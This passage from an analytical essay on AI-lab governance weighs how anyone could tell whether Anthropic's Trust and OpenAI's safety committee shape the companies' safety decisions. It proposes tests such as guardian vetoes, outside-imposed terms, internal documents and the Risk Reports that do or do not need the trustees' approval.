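Even a fair rating could not show that the terms caused the policies. Founders who fear AI are likely to choose both a protective structure and cautious rules, so the two would appear together even if the structure had no effect. Amodei, who had already written most of OpenAI's charter, might have run a careful company even with an ordinary board.

A case in which a guardian overruled management on safety would most clearly separate the effect of the terms from the founders' own caution. If the Trust refused to approve a Risk Report and Anthropic withheld the model, the founders' caution could not explain the result. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, similarly says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She also wonders whether labs will relax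 their safeguards under competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything.

Terms that outsiders impose are also useful evidence, because the founders did not choose them. The attorneys general imposed conditions on OpenAI in 2025, so a marked change in its conduct afterwards might have been due to those conditions. But Kolter told Fortune that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, which makes them a weaker test.

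Researchers could also study cases where a term changes but the founders stay. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 reduced the Trust's power over the board and left the founders in place. If the company now weakens its safety rules faster than its rivals do, the Trust was probably holding it back. If nothing changes, the founders' own views were probably more important. A single company's history could never prove either explanation. The reverse test will be possible when most of the founders have left and the Trust remains.

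### The case for an unseen effect

The best argument that the terms have already worked is that managers avoid proposing things a guardian would reject. For example, an Anthropic executive might want to release a model before the staff have finished testing it. She knows that the trustees could ask for an outside review and that the reviewers could publish their criticisms, so she waits three weeks for the tests. The Trust would then have changed her decision even though the trustees never heard about the original plan.

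Protective terms can discourage outsiders in the same way. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter's directors, who would have had to accept Musk's high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors would be freer to refuse because the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC). A bidder who expects them to refuse may never make an offer, so the terms could prevent a takeover without leaving any visible evidence.

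Some testimony is consistent with this. When Kanika Bahl left the Trust, she said in a statement published by Anthropic that she was impressed by how seriously its leaders approached safety. She had seen far more than any outsider. But people are usually polite in such announcements, and leaders who were already serious about safety would have given the Trust little to change.

A guardian can also hold back because it anticipates how others will react. Stein-Perlman worried that trustees would avoid provoking an override, and OpenAI's committee may similarly decide not to request a delay that management would resent. If a guardian rarely intervenes, outsiders cannot tell whether managers already respect it or it has given up.

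Researchers could use internal documents to tell the two apart. The most useful would be drafts of Risk Reports from before and after the trustees' briefings, or messages in which managers dropped a plan because of what the Trust might think. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public. Musk's lawsuit exposed years of private emails and messages at OpenAI, and California's lawsuit may expose similar records from the Safety and Security Committee. Former trustees could also describe particular decisions, if their duties of confidentiality allow it.

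Under Anthropic's rules, some Risk Reports need the trustees' approval and others are only sent to them, so comparing the two groups is another way to test whether the Trust affects decisions. If managers fear the Trust, they should take more care over the reports that need its approval. They might also rewrite a report so that it no longer needed approval, which would show that they took the veto seriously but would not improve safety.
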